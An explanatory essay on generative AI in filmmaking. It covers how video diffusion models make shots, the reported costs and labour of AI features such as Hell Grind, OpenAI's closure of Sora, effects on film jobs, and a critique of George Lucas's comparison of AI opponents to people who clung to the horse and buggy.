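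Brian Knep, who wrote software for the device at ILM, recalls that some people there felt the company should do all the work itself, and that Tippett's team was worried about its livelihood. Dutra says the device was meant to keep Tippett's studio "in the Jurassic Park game". It succeeded, and Tippett went on to supervise computer animation. Tom St. Amand, whom Tippett had hired to build and animate puppets, helped build the devices instead.

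*Jurassic Park, Animation, and Scientific Visualization* argues that the joke about extinction exaggerates what happened, since the team stayed on as advisers. The people did keep working, but the foam and latex dinosaurs they had planned never reached the screen. Few projectionists could have moved into a similar role, because their skill with reels and lamps was no use when films arrived on hard drives.

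Computer effects did create jobs, but in the United States the growth seems to have been mainly in freelance work, if the official figures are comparable at all. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* counted 31,120 multimedia artists and animators, and the May 2005 estimates counted 23,790. The bureau's *Special effects artists and animators* puts the number of jobs at about 57,100 in 2024. The earlier counts came from employers and left out the self-employed, who held 62% of the 2024 jobs. Without them, the 2024 figure is about 21,700, lower than in 2000. Only 12% of the 2024 jobs, or about 6,900, were at film and video companies, and many of the others were in games, software and advertising.

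### How did photographic film survive?

By 2014 Fujifilm had stopped making film for movies, and its rival Kodak was considering closing its film factory in Rochester, New York. Christopher Nolan, Quentin Tarantino, Martin Scorsese, J.J. Abrams and Judd Apatow urged the studios to keep film available. Bob Weinstein, whose company joined an agreement to do so, said that otherwise he couldn't "look some of our filmmakers in the eyes".

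*Movie studios. Kodak team up to save film, for now* (Satzman, 2014) reported that the studios had agreed to buy up to 450 million feet of film a year. That is almost exactly what Kodak had sold in 2013, so the deal would at best stop the decline. Many people doubted it would do even that. Studio Daily's *Is Hollywood Just Paying 'Lip Service' to 35mm Filmmaking?* (2014) reported in October that Kodak was about to cut 85 jobs, and quoted a local financial analyst who believed the company had made only about a tenth of the film it had planned for the year.

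Celluloid Junkie wrote that the directors could be accused of short-sightedness for clinging to a familiar tool instead of accepting that tools change. Lucas makes much the same criticism of his man with the buggy. Scorsese's answer was that nobody would tell young artists to throw away their paints because an iPad is easier to carry.

Kodak signed the final contracts in February 2015. The Los Angeles Times' *Kodak reaches agreement with studios to help keep making movie film* (2015) lists all six major studios. Bosley's *Kodak Announces Deals with 6 Studios* adds that each signed its own multi-year contract. Abrams was then making *The Force Awakens*, the first *Star Wars* film since Lucas sold Lucasfilm, and he shot it on Kodak film.

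Film has since recovered a little. American Cinematographer's *Kodak Touts Rebound at ASC Clubhouse* reported that sales of 16mm film had nearly doubled since 2015. More recently, Desowitz (2026) reports in *Eastman Kodak* that, according to the company, 200 features were shot on film in 2025, some of them still in production, and movie film revenue has risen 35% since 2023. Kodak has a commercial interest in promoting film, and growth from such a low base can easily sound dramatic. But Webb (2026) notes in *Film Labs* that half of the best picture nominees at the 2026 Academy Awards, which Kodak had no say in choosing, used film. In May, Kodak (2026) listed seven films shot on its stock among the competitors for the Palme d'Or at Cannes.

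Nolan's *The Odyssey* (2026) is the biggest recent example. It is the first feature shot entirely on Imax film cameras, which can run for only about three minutes before they need reloading. Webb reports in *Shooting The Odyssey on film* that Kodak supplied over two million feet of 65mm film for the cameras and about eight million feet of 70mm film for the prints. Kodak had shut part of its factory for five weeks in 2024 to upgrade the equipment. When more cinemas asked for prints, its staff worked overtime and through Christmas.

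Kodak is in a much better position than it was in 2014, but all that film comes to about ten million feet, less than a quarter of what 4,000 ordinary prints would once have needed. Kodak is also the only company left that makes colour movie film on a large scale, so if it stopped, Nolan would have no obvious alternative supplier.

### Who had a say?

Lucas was right that digital would become the standard, and resistance didn't prevent this. But "nothing you can do about it" describes the projectionists' experience much better than anyone else's. People who had something to bargain with got better terms, and some of them also kept the old technology going. Cinema chains owned the screens, so they could hold out for a subsidy. Tippett's animators knew something that the computer artists didn't. Studios wanted Nolan's and Tarantino's movies, so they bought film stock to please the two directors.

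Lucas predicted the technology correctly, but cinemas didn't adopt it on the terms he wanted. He had imagined that digital projection would let a young filmmaker take a home-made movie to the local multiplex and ask for a showing. In 2006 he complained that this still couldn't happen, and called it "a matter of greed and control". By then the studios had written the standard for digital projection and were working out who would pay. Bordwell concludes that the change strengthened the major studios and the biggest cinema chains, and threatened small cinemas and independent distributors.

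## Does AI make films much easier to make?

*Gods Don't Give Gifts*, a science fiction film by Zack London, opened at a Los Angeles cinema on 4 December 2026. London had built his following with AI shorts online. According to CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026), generative AI created every image in the film. Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026) quotes London saying that about 31 people worked on it and that the team put in 60-hour weeks for a year.

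In May, an AI company had announced that 15 people made a feature in two weeks. Both accounts may well be true. A video generation model can produce a good-looking clip of a few seconds very cheaply, but most of the work in an AI film goes into getting the right clip and then several hundred more that match it.

### How a model makes a shot

Few of the clips that developers use for training come with a useful description, so developers often have another AI model write the captions.

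Raw video is too bulky to work on directly. Five seconds at 1,280 × 720 pixels and 24 frames a second comes to 120 frames, and each pixel needs three colour values:

1,280 × 720 × 120 × 3 = 331,776,000 numbers

So developers first train a compression program with two halves. An encoder turns the clip into a much smaller set of numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the clip from them. The companies with the strongest models publish few details, but Alibaba released an earlier model, Wan 2.1, openly in 2025. Its encoder shrinks the width and height eightfold and the number of frames about fourfold, and stores 16 numbers at each remaining position:

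160 × 90 × 30 × 16 = 6,912,000 numbers

This is a 48th of the original. The rebuilt clip looks nearly the same, although small lettering and distant faces can suffer.

The main model works only on compressed clips. During training, software mixes a compressed clip *z* with random noise *ε*. The amount of noise, *t*, runs from 0 (a clean clip) to 1 (nothing but noise):

*zₜ* = (1 − *t*)*z* + *tε*

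The model receives this mixture, the value of *t* and the caption, and estimates *ε* − *z*, the direction from the clip towards the noise. The software compares this estimate with the correct value and adjusts the model slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times with different clips and amounts of noise.

Suppose one number in a clip is 0.8 and the software mixes it half and half with a noise value of −0.4. The mixture is 0.2, and the model should output the noise minus the original number, −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. Subtracting half of that from the mixture recovers the original number, 0.2 − 0.5 × (−1.2) = 0.8.

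When someone asks for a new shot, the software has no original clip to recover, so it fills the compressed grid with random numbers. The model uses the user's description in place of the caption to estimate which direction leads away from the noise, and the software takes a small step that way. The software may repeat the estimate and step 50 times. At first the noise is compatible with almost any clip, so the early steps settle only the broad layout and movement. Later steps add details such as skin and cloth. The decoder then turns the finished grid into frames.

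Most systems also exaggerate the effect of the description. At each step the model makes one estimate with the description, *v₁*, and one without it, *v₀*, and the software uses

*v* = *v₀* + *w*(*v₁* − *v₀*)

If *w* is 1, the result is the estimate made with the description. A larger *w*, such as 5, makes the shot follow the description more closely, but too large a value tends to make pictures look harsh and over-coloured.

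### Why the next shot doesn't match

The model starts a second shot from fresh noise. "A tired woman of forty with brown hair" fits millions of women, so the model may produce a different one each time. Sets have the same problem. If the camera turns to face the wall behind the actor, the model has to generate that wall, and it may put the door somewhere else on the next attempt. ILM's dinosaurs didn't change between shots because artists had built each one as a single computer model and used it throughout.

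Faces and sets are steadier within a clip because the model processes all the clip's frames together. But this takes a lot of computation. A model like Wan 2.1 divides a compressed five-second clip into about 108,000 patches and compares each patch with every other, which makes nearly 12 billion pairs at every layer of the network. Doubling the length of the clip quadruples the number of pairs. This is one reason clips are still short. gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) put the standard length at 15 to 30 seconds in November.

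Filmmakers usually keep characters and sets consistent between clips by giving the model pictures as well as words. According to *From Screenplay to Screen*, the AI company Genvid's account of the film *The Seeker*, the filmmaker broke the script into shots and built a library of reference images for every character and set. A model can use one of these images as the first frame of a clip and continue from there. The AI video platform Higgsfield advises customers to train a reusable identity for any recurring character, because a face described again in every prompt "drifts between generations".

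Filmmakers differ on how long their prompts need to be. Higgsfield's own team used prompts of around 3,000 words for its first feature, according to Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film*. These specified the lens and lighting, and included the instruction "no floating props". But in Gregory Agency's *What one filmmaker learned making a feature film with AI*, a filmmaker named Krakovsky, who made a feature in 30 days, says she needed only one long sentence and a sheet of reference images to keep her 1960s Liverpool looking consistent. Newer models probably need less instruction, and a documentary look may also be more forgiving than a fantasy about a portal to the underworld.

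Reference pictures help less with action. If an actor picks up a cup with her left hand in a wide shot, she has to do the same in the close-up, and a portrait of her doesn't show which hand she used. Higgsfield's chief executive, Alex Mashrabov, told Screen Daily that scenes with several characters were still especially hard. Some shots took hundreds of attempts before everyone was in the right place, and he described "a feeling of a slot machine".

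One way to keep characters' faces consistent is to film real actors and generate everything else with AI, as the makers of the Korean horror film *Apartment* did. Google Cloud says most models lose coherence well before feature length and that *Apartment* had to keep its rooms and characters consistent for 60 minutes. Google Cloud has an interest in the story because the production used Google's image model.

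### What could the best models do by late 2026?

DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型*, a Chinese test of four rival models, reports that on 5 November Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash took first place in both video rankings on Arena, a site where people vote on AI output, and that Google cut the model's price by 30% at the same time. In the following week's ranking, 金融界's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) listed two versions of ByteDance's Seedance sixth and seventh and Alibaba's Wan 3.0 eighth. gen-ai.news reported that one of the top three models on a different site's ranking was an open-weights model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers.

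Kuaishou's Kling 4.0 can make a 30-second clip in 4K, which is sharper than most cinema projectors can show. Vidu Q4, from the Chinese company Shengshu, accepts up to 15 reference images and three audio samples for one clip. 钛媒体's *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了* gives Vidu Q4's lowest price as 0.09 yuan a second, just over one US cent. Most leading models now generate sound along with the picture.

These rankings are based on people comparing short clips without being told which model made them. This fairly tests how good a clip looks, but not whether a face stays the same for 250 shots or how many attempts a director throws away. According to DoNews, people who use the models every day complain that a lead character's face changes from one shot to the next, shop signs turn into gibberish, punches seem to have no force, and noodles twirl unconvincingly around chopsticks. The DoNews writer spent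 100 yuan on just a few test videos.

Another approach avoids some of these problems. DoNews' *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (2026) describes people using general AI models to make videos by writing code or operating 3D software. Claude Opus 5.5 can program an animated advertisement, and GPT-6 Astra can operate Blender and Unreal Engine, which artists already use for 3D work. If a title is the wrong colour, the user can ask the model to change a few lines of code and leave everything else alone, whereas a video generation model might change the whole shot. So far people mostly use this approach for explainers, motion graphics and other simple commercial work. But a 3D scene also stays the same from shot to shot, so the approach might eventually suit films better than generating every clip from noise.

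### What have productions reported?

Producers and AI companies have published figures for several films and series. They usually benefit when the figures are low, and no auditor has checked them.

Netflix used generative AI for a collapsing building in the Argentine series *El Eternauta* (2025). Its co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, told investors that the team finished the sequence ten times faster than it could have with traditional tools, and that the show couldn't have afforded it otherwise. He didn't say how many hours or dollars it took. Nobody made the same sequence with traditional tools, so "ten times" is an estimate. Amazon's biblical series *House of David* used AI much more widely. Its creator, Jon Erwin, said the second season had more than 350 AI shots. These were part of a conventional production with actors and a crew.

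In 2025, Rob Bredow showed ILM's *Star Wars: Field Guide*, a video of hybrid animals, at TED. According to ILM, one artist, Landis Fields, generated the two minutes of footage in about two weeks. ILM presented it as a test of what a visit to a new *Star Wars* planet might feel like. It was an odd showcase for a company that had spent decades inventing animals nobody had seen before, and viewers mocked the creatures for looking like animals from Earth stuck together. This may be partly because of how these models learn, since a model trained on captioned footage has many examples of crocodiles and turtles to combine but none of an animal without a name. A designer could have drawn a new creature first and given the model the drawing, but that would have taken longer.

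The best-documented AI feature is *Hell Grind*, a 95-minute fantasy about four thieves who open a portal to the underworld. Higgsfield showed it in Cannes in May 2026, at a side event rather than in the festival itself. The company says 15 directors, cinematographers and editors generated it in about two weeks for under $500,000. The Philippine Herald's *Trailer Launched For History-Making AI Feature Film, Hell Grind*, which carried the announcement, says $400,000 of this went on computing. The filmmakers had been developing the idea and script for several years, so the two weeks cover only the last stage. It is also unclear, according to No Film School's *Watch the Trailer for the AI Sci-Fi Heist Feature Film*, whether the budget was what Higgsfield spent or what the footage would cost on its platform.

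Higgsfield's second feature, *The Cully Hill Boys*, cost more. Semafor's *AI startup produces fully AI-generated feature-length film* (2026) reported that the 110-minute comedy about East London rappers took four weeks and had a $2 million budget, half of it for AI. The film used licensed likenesses of celebrities, which may account for some of the other half. Semafor liked the human-written script but noticed an "over-polished sheen" and a character who reacted far too calmly to a violent beating.

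Ash Koosha, an exiled Iranian filmmaker in London, made the 74-minute film *Dreams of Violets* in about three months, without actors, for $2,000, according to Prof G Media's *the 2000 movie*. The film was inspired by the killing of protesters in Iran in January 2026. China Daily's *Five-person crew completes AI feature in 48 days* (2026) reports that the crew made the film in China. Dean's *A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film* (2026) describes how Kévin Mendiboure spent 242 hours working alone on *Catacombs*, a short he had wanted to make for ten years.

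Doug Liman's *Bitcoin: Killing Satoshi*, with Casey Affleck and Gal Gadot, is at the expensive end of films made with AI, which it used to create settings around real actors. *Inside Doug Liman's $70 Million AI-Made Movie* (Zemler, 2026) puts the budget at $70 million.

| Production | What AI made | Length or shots | Time and people | Cost | Who supplied the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *El Eternauta* | A building collapse | One sequence | "Ten times faster" | – | Netflix |
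| *House of David*, season 2 | Effects shots | Over 350 shots | – | – | Its creator |
| *Star Wars: Field Guide* | All images | Two minutes | One artist, two weeks | – | ILM |
| *Hell Grind* | All images | 95 minutes | 15 people, two weeks | Under $500,000 | Higgsfield |
| *The Cully Hill Boys* | All images | 110 minutes | Four weeks | $2 million | Higgsfield |
| *Dreams of Violets* | All images | 74 minutes | Three months | $2,000 | Its makers |
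| *Catacombs* | All images | A short, from 3,229 attempts | One person, 242 hours | – | Its director |
| *Gods Don't Give Gifts* | All images | A feature | About 31 people, one year | – | Its director |
| *Bitcoin: Killing Satoshi* | Settings | A feature | A full crew | $70 million | Its producers |

The costs differ so much partly because they cover different things. Koosha's $2,000 can't include a normal wage for three months of his time, while Liman's budget included pay for stars. The labour figures differ nearly as much. If 15 people worked ten hours a day for 14 days on *Hell Grind*, they put in 2,100 hours. If all 31 people on *Gods Don't Give Gifts* worked 60 hours a week for a year, the total would be about 96,700. Some probably came and went, but even half that total would be 23 times the labour of *Hell Grind*.

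Critics complained that the plot of *Hell Grind* made no sense, so a longer schedule might have helped, but TheWrap's *The Company Behind AI Film ‘Hell Grind’* describes the film as technically stunning. Higgsfield made it largely to show that its tools could produce a feature at all, and London wanted people to buy tickets.

### What does a usable second cost?

*Hell Grind* is the best film for working this out, because Higgsfield disclosed how much footage it rejected. The team generated 16,181 clips to get 253 shots for the first 25 minutes, or 64 attempts for every shot it kept. Each attempt produced about 15 seconds. The 25 minutes therefore came from

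16,181 × 15 = 242,715 seconds

of generated footage, or more than 67 hours. Only 1,500 seconds ended up on screen, so the team generated about 162 seconds for each one it used. Part of that loss comes from trimming, since the average finished shot lasts only six seconds.

The whole film lasts 5,700 seconds, so computing cost

$400,000 ÷ 5,700 = about $70 per finished second

If the team rejected footage at the same rate throughout, it generated about 922,000 seconds of footage at roughly 43 cents per second. An estimate based only on the film's length would be about $2,500, which leaves out the $397,500 spent on rejected footage.

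People had to write the prompts, watch the results, choose between them, correct mistakes and edit the film. At an assumed $50 an hour, the 2,100 hours of labour would cost $105,000, or $18 per finished second. This fits Higgsfield's total quite well, since the company had up to $100,000 left after paying for computing. Computing and labour together come to about $88 a second.

Mashrabov estimated that a comparable traditional film would cost around $50 million, or nearly $8,800 a second. That may be too high, since he sells the AI alternative and a $50 million film would normally have well-known actors and a plot that critics could follow. But even if his estimate is ten times too high, the AI film still cost a tenth as much as a traditional one would.

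Computing is likely to become a smaller share of the cost. At Vidu's lowest price, 162 generated seconds would cost less than 15 yuan, or a little over $2, although the cheapest setting probably wouldn't look good enough for a cinema. People's time would then be the main expense. If a director spent even half the maximum hours of *Gods Don't Give Gifts* on a film the length of *Hell Grind*, at the same $50 an hour, labour alone would cost over $400 per finished second, which would still be cheap for a science fiction feature.

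Most of the savings come from not having to film or build anything, and a particular director can quickly use them up by asking for many attempts. A platform has some reason to reduce the number of attempts, because customers who waste money may leave, but it also gets paid for each one. Higgsfield tells its users, "You Pay for Attempts, Not Finished Videos".

### Why did OpenAI close Sora?

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora, six months after releasing a popular app for it. The product has been unavailable since 26 April, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). Software developers kept access until September.

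Cost was a large part of the reason OpenAI left video generation. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, says Sora was losing about $1 million a day. Its daily users peaked at around a million and soon fell by more than half. Generating a video takes far more computing than generating a page of text, and too few people paid for it. OpenAI would also have had to train an expensive new model to keep up, because Sora 2 Pro had fallen to 19th place in one ranking.

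OpenAI told Axios that it was discontinuing Sora to narrow its focus and its use of staff and computers, at a time when all the leading AI companies were short of processing power (*OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, 2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) also reported that OpenAI was trying to simplify its products. Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator* dismissed talk of "focus" and said the real reason was that Sora would never make a profit.

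The two explanations, high running costs and a shortage of chips, are mostly compatible. OpenAI could have kept losing money on Sora for longer, as it has on other products. But it had a limited number of chips and moved Sora's to a new model for coding and business customers, who pay better. Film Stories was right to blame the running costs, but the shortage of chips better explains the timing.

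The closure also ended the Disney deal that had worried Mark Hamill. Axios reported that no money had changed hands.

Sora failed as an app for making funny clips, which is weaker evidence about film production. A studio will pay much more for a usable shot than a teenager will for a funny clip. Investors are still funding AI video, and Kling raised nearly $3 billion in November at a valuation of about $18 billion. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported in October that OpenAI was planning to bring Sora back. *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, 2026) relayed that OpenAI was talking to a start-up founded by the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg, Sora's former research head Bill Peebles and a former finance chief of Dropbox. They want to turn Sora into a tool for professional filmmakers. The two sides hadn't agreed terms, and it wasn't clear whether the start-up would get the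 model itself.

Still, any filmmaker who had planned a production around Sora had a problem. A director can keep using a camera after its manufacturer stops making it, but most AI models run on the computers of a company that can withdraw them. Filmmakers can avoid this by running open-weights models themselves, if they can afford the hardware.

### Easier for whom?

Lucas said AI makes movies easier "for us". So far it has most clearly helped directors who want to make something spectacular but don't have the money. Koosha could hardly have filmed in Iran. London called AI a new form of CGI that lets his team do things that would otherwise be "prohibitively expensive". Aitore Zholdaskali, a co-director of *Hell Grind*, had spent ten years getting his first traditional feature made.

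Studios gain too. They could already afford effects, but AI lets them make more for the same money, or the same effects for less. AI does little to lower a star's fee, and almost no one can afford a $70 million budget even now.

Beginners gain less than the advertisements suggest. *Hell Grind* took 15 professionals with experience in traditional film. Higgsfield's co-founder Mahi de Silva told TheWrap that people who understand lenses, lighting and set design can use that knowledge with AI. The company's teacher, Adil Alimzhanov, first trains new users to spot "slop", such as skin that is too smooth or lighting that is too perfect. A beginner can make an impressive shot on the first afternoon but may not see what is wrong with it. AI also doesn't make the script any easier to write, and Mendiboure considers the script the most important part of a movie, with or without AI.

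Getting people to watch a film may even become harder if many more people can make one. London had over 1.5 million Instagram followers before he approached cinemas, and his producer used the number of views as a selling point. Koosha or Mendiboure would have had much less to show a cinema owner. *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following* (Cheng, 2026) presents the release as a test of whether a following like London's will pay to see an AI film.

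Lucas was right about much of this. AI makes it much easier to produce images for a film, especially of things that would be expensive to build or dangerous to film. It helps much less with a drama about two people in a kitchen, which needs a kitchen and two good actors. AI might even make that film harder to make, because regenerating a shot to make a character angrier can also change details of the room, which stay the same when an actor repeats a take.

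### Has AI already cost film workers their jobs?

Film work was disappearing before video generation models were good enough to replace anyone. The American network FX counted 599 scripted series in 2022 and 516 in 2023, a fall of 14%. Streaming companies were cutting their spending, and writers and actors were on strike for much of 2023. OpenAI didn't show its video model Sora to the public until February 2024. When Technicolor, the owner of the large effects company MPC, collapsed in February 2025, its management blamed the slow recovery from the pandemic, a costly corporate split and the writers' strike.

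AI may have had an effect since then, but a fall in employment can't show whether it did, because fewer productions would have meant fewer jobs anyway. The hours artists spend on each shot would be a better measure, though effects companies rarely publish such figures. If those hours fell sharply for tracing outlines but not for work that AI does badly, AI would be the obvious explanation.

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the consultancy CVL Economics, which predicted in January 2024 that generative AI would disrupt about 204,000 American entertainment jobs within three years. The Animation Guild, the union for American animation workers, helped commission the report. The forecast relied on a survey of 300 industry leaders, three quarters of whom said AI had already helped to remove, reduce or merge jobs in their divisions. Their answers are evidence of effects that had already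 happened, but the survey recorded impressions and didn't measure how many people lost their jobs. The forecast is hard to check even now, with the three years almost over, because "disrupted" can also mean that a job has changed.

*The Limits of Disruption: AI and the Persistence of VFX Labour*, an academic article about visual effects, is more skeptical. It compares news coverage from the first half of 2025 with interviews with visual effects workers. Interviews are a good way to learn which tasks AI can handle, but they can't show how many jobs have been lost. The models have also improved considerably since mid-2025.

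People in the industry disagree about what comes next. Kevin Reilly, a former studio executive who now runs an AI company, told TheWrap in *Doug Liman's AI Film Hit a Nerve in Hollywood* that work "doesn't disappear, it shifts", with new jobs in managing and guiding the technology. He conceded that this isn't easy for the people it displaces. Ryan Kavanaugh, the producer of *Killing Satoshi*, pointed out that the film had a full crew, including costume designers, grips and gaffers. Both men have a financial interest in AI, though Kavanaugh was describing a crew that existed rather than predicting future jobs. The people with the most to lose on such a film are those who would have built the sets, scouted the locations or created the backgrounds by hand.

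Whether AI destroys jobs depends largely on whether the film or shot would have been made without it. If Netflix really couldn't have afforded the collapsing building in *El Eternauta* without AI, no effects artist lost that work. If it could have, and AI did the job in a tenth of the time, Netflix would need to order ten times as many shots to keep the same artists busy. Animation jobs are especially at risk. A major studio's animated feature usually employs several hundred people, while London needed about 31. His film added those jobs, at least temporarily, but a studio that switched to his methods would cut many more.

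The AI films made so far differ in how they use actors. *Dreams of Violets* had none, while *Gods Don't Give Gifts* used human actors for every voice. *The Cully Hill Boys* licensed the faces of people such as the fighter Israel Adesanya, so he could appear in a feature without spending weeks on set, but the extras who might have appeared with him got no work. Producers can also recreate actors who have died. *First major film made with AI imagery opens in cinemas* (2026) mentions a clip from *As Deep as the Grave* that recreates a younger Val Kilmer, who died in 2025. There is no reliable count of the acting jobs lost to AI. Projectionists' losses were obvious because they had one job and nearly every cinema bought the machine that did it. Actors' losses are harder to trace, because an actor who isn't called for a day's crowd work usually won't find out whether the production used AI, moved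 abroad or never got made.

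## Is opposing AI like preferring horses to cars?

Everyone knows how the story of the horse and the car ended, which makes it a handy comparison. But Lucas draws a lot from it. To get from the car's success to "There's nothing you can do about it" and "That's progress", he needs three things to be true of AI in filmmaking:

- Filmmakers will use it widely.
- Nobody can influence how they use it.
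- The result will be better than what came before.

The car's success shows that people will adopt a useful machine despite serious faults, which gives some support to the prediction that AI will spread. But people can still influence how a technology spreads. A forecast in 1900 that cars would replace horses would have been correct whether or not Americans later had to take driving tests, buy insurance or wear seat belts.

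Widespread use doesn't prove progress either, since cigarettes and leaded petrol also spread around the world. Buying a car shows that the buyer thought it was worth the price, but the pedestrians it might hit have no say in the purchase.

Whether Lucas is right depends largely on whom he means by "you." One man with a buggy could do nothing about cars, and one effects artist who refuses to use AI may lose the job to someone who will. Legislatures, courts and unions have more power. If Lucas means that individuals can't stop AI on their own, he is probably right, but few of his critics think they can.

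### How quickly did cars replace horses?

In 1900 the United States had 8,000 registered motor vehicles, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Our Nation's Highways 2026* (2026), and 2.94 million horses kept away from farms, according to the US Department of Agriculture. By 1910 there were 470,000 vehicles, but the number of non-farm horses had also grown, and they still outnumbered vehicles by nearly seven to one. Someone who preferred the horse and buggy could have cited that ratio, but by 1920 there were more than five vehicles for every non-farm horse.

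The farm figures in the table come from Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*.

| Year | Horses not on farms | Horses and mules on farms | Registered motor vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 2.94 million | – | 8,000 |
| 1910 | 3.18 million | – | 470,000 |
| 1920 | 1.71 million | almost 26 million | 9.2 million |
| 1930 | – | 19.1 million | 27 million |
| 1940 | – | 14.5 million | 32 million |
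| 1950 | – | 7.8 million | 49 million |
| 1958 | – | 3.3 million | 68 million |

Most American horses worked on farms, where tractors replaced them much more slowly. In 1940 there was only one tractor for every four farms. Tractors were faster, and Csorba cites a study from the South in which tractors cut the operating cost of some jobs by up to half. But a farmer with a few acres of cotton or tobacco often couldn't afford one. In 1954, 17% of farms still had horses or mules and no tractor.

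Lucas's comparison therefore works well as a long-run prediction, but it is less useful to someone who needs to know whether AI will take over a particular job in five years or forty.

### What did opponents of cars win?

Some early opponents of cars got them banned. Mackinac Island, a Michigan resort, banned them in 1898, and visitors still get around by horse, by bicycle or on foot. The Swiss canton of Graubünden banned them in 1900, and its voters kept the ban until 1925. Bans like these could last in small or remote places but did little to slow the spread of cars elsewhere.

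Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which Parliament wrote with steam engines in mind, required someone to walk ahead of any self-propelled vehicle on the road, at first carrying a red flag. Parliament exempted light vehicles in 1896, just as cars were becoming practical.

In 1923, more than 40,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for devices that would stop cars going faster than 25 miles an hour. Car dealers and motorists' clubs campaigned against the idea, and voters rejected it. In *Fighting Traffic* (2008), the historian Peter Norton describes how the car industry then worked to change what people thought streets were for. Pedestrians had always walked where they liked, and the industry promoted the idea that those who did so were "jaywalkers". The opponents lost, but the industry wouldn't have needed to campaign if nobody could influence how cars spread.

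Governments also made rules for the cars they allowed. New York began requiring owners to register in 1901, when the law affected fewer than 1,000 vehicles. Massachusetts and Missouri introduced driver's licences in 1903, though many states didn't test drivers until decades later. Massachusetts made liability insurance compulsory from 1927, so that injured people were more likely to be compensated.

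Safety standards for the cars themselves took much longer. Congress didn't authorise national ones until 1966, when the country had 94 million vehicles. By then, nearly 1.5 million people had died on American roads, according to the annual figures Cain compiled in *Motor vehicle traffic fatalities and fatality rates*.

### Why did driving get safer?

In 1921, 24.08 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. By 1929 the rate had fallen to 14.97. (The heading of Cain's table gives the unit as one million miles, but the same series in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Transportation Indicators for Motor Vehicles and Airlines* confirms that it should be 100 million.) The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) estimates a rate of 1.10 for 2025, the latest full year, or 36,640 deaths.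 At the 1921 rate, the same amount of driving would have killed about 800,000 people.

CDC's *Motor-Vehicle Safety* (1999) gives much of the credit to public health work that began in the 1960s. William Haddon, the doctor who ran the new federal safety agency, looked separately at the driver, the vehicle and the road, and at what could help before, during and after a crash. Carmakers added head rests, shatter-resistant windscreens and steering wheels that absorbed some of the impact. Road builders put up guardrails and poles that broke away when hit. States passed tougher drink-driving laws.

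This can't be the whole explanation, because the death rate had already fallen 77% between 1921 and 1966. Better roads and brakes, more experienced drivers and the early traffic laws probably all helped, but their effects are hard to separate.

There is also a more awkward possibility. In 1949 the British statistician R. J. Smeed found that he could estimate a country's annual road deaths, *D*, fairly well from its number of vehicles, *n*, and its population, *p*:

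*D* = 0.0003 × (*np*²)^(1/3)

Under this formula, doubling the number of vehicles raises deaths by only 26%, so deaths per vehicle fall as cars spread. The formula doesn't include safety laws. If it always held everywhere, Lucas could argue that the problem had mostly resolved on its own.

For the United States it works surprisingly well at first. It gives about 19,000 deaths for 1925, when there were actually 20,771, and about 46,000 for 1966, when there were 50,894. But for 2024 it gives about 97,000, while NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* puts the number at 39,254. Something changed after 1966 that the spread of cars doesn't explain. Better emergency medicine must account for some of the difference, but the timing fits the CDC's account.

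Seat belts are better evidence that rules mattered, because the belts were already in cars. In 1981, only about 11% of Americans wore them. States began requiring people to wear them in 1984, and 68% did by 1997. Where police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, death rates fell by 13% to 46%.

The improvement hasn't been steady. The death rate per mile rose 15% between 2019 and 2023, according to the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*, and was slightly lower in 2014 than in 2025. Claims Journal's *Traffic Fatalities Down in First Half of 2025* (2025) reports that the council credits the recent fall to states and towns that worked on roads, speeds, vehicles, drivers and care after crashes.

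Digital Camera World's writer called for a world in which "AI exists, but we do indeed do something about it", rejecting both the idea that nothing can be done about AI and the idea that it shouldn't exist. That is roughly what happened with cars, so Lucas's example fits his critic's position fairly well. But the writer doesn't say what should be done, and with cars that took decades to work out. The delay harmed people who drove before anyone required safer cars.

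### Was the man with the buggy right?

Lucas's imagined critic was right about breakdowns, fuel and tanks, but the three problems turned out very differently.

Breakdowns became much less of a problem. In 2022, half the vehicles in American households were at least eight years old, and about a quarter were 15 or older. People probably wouldn't keep so many old vehicles if they broke down often.

Fuel became a bigger problem than he could have known. Americans drove 3.3 trillion miles in 2024, mostly by burning petrol and diesel, which contributes to climate change. For much of the twentieth century, their petrol also contained poisonous lead. Horses need feeding too, and they leave manure in the street, so petrol must have seemed clean at first.

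Britain first used tanks in 1916, at the Battle of the Somme. Their design owed more to the tracked farm tractor than to the family car, but the engine made both tanks and cars possible. Armies had killed people from horseback for thousands of years, so the buggy's owner couldn't claim that horses had played no part in war.

Lucas doesn't mention crashes, which killed far more Americans than tanks did. The omission is odd because he wanted to be a racing driver until a near-fatal crash ended that ambition.

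The man's complaints suggest a way to judge which of AI's faults will go away. Breakdowns annoy the person who bought the car, so a manufacturer that prevents them will sell more cars. Exhaust mostly bothers other people, and manufacturers did little about it until governments made them. AI companies have a commercial reason to fix gibberish shop signs and faces that change between shots, because their customers complain about them. They have less reason to worry about an artist whose pictures they trained on, since the artist isn't the customer.

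### The best case for the comparison

Even so, Lucas could make a good argument for his view. Buyers usually end up choosing a tool that does the job better for less money, and its early faults are a poor guide to what it will become.

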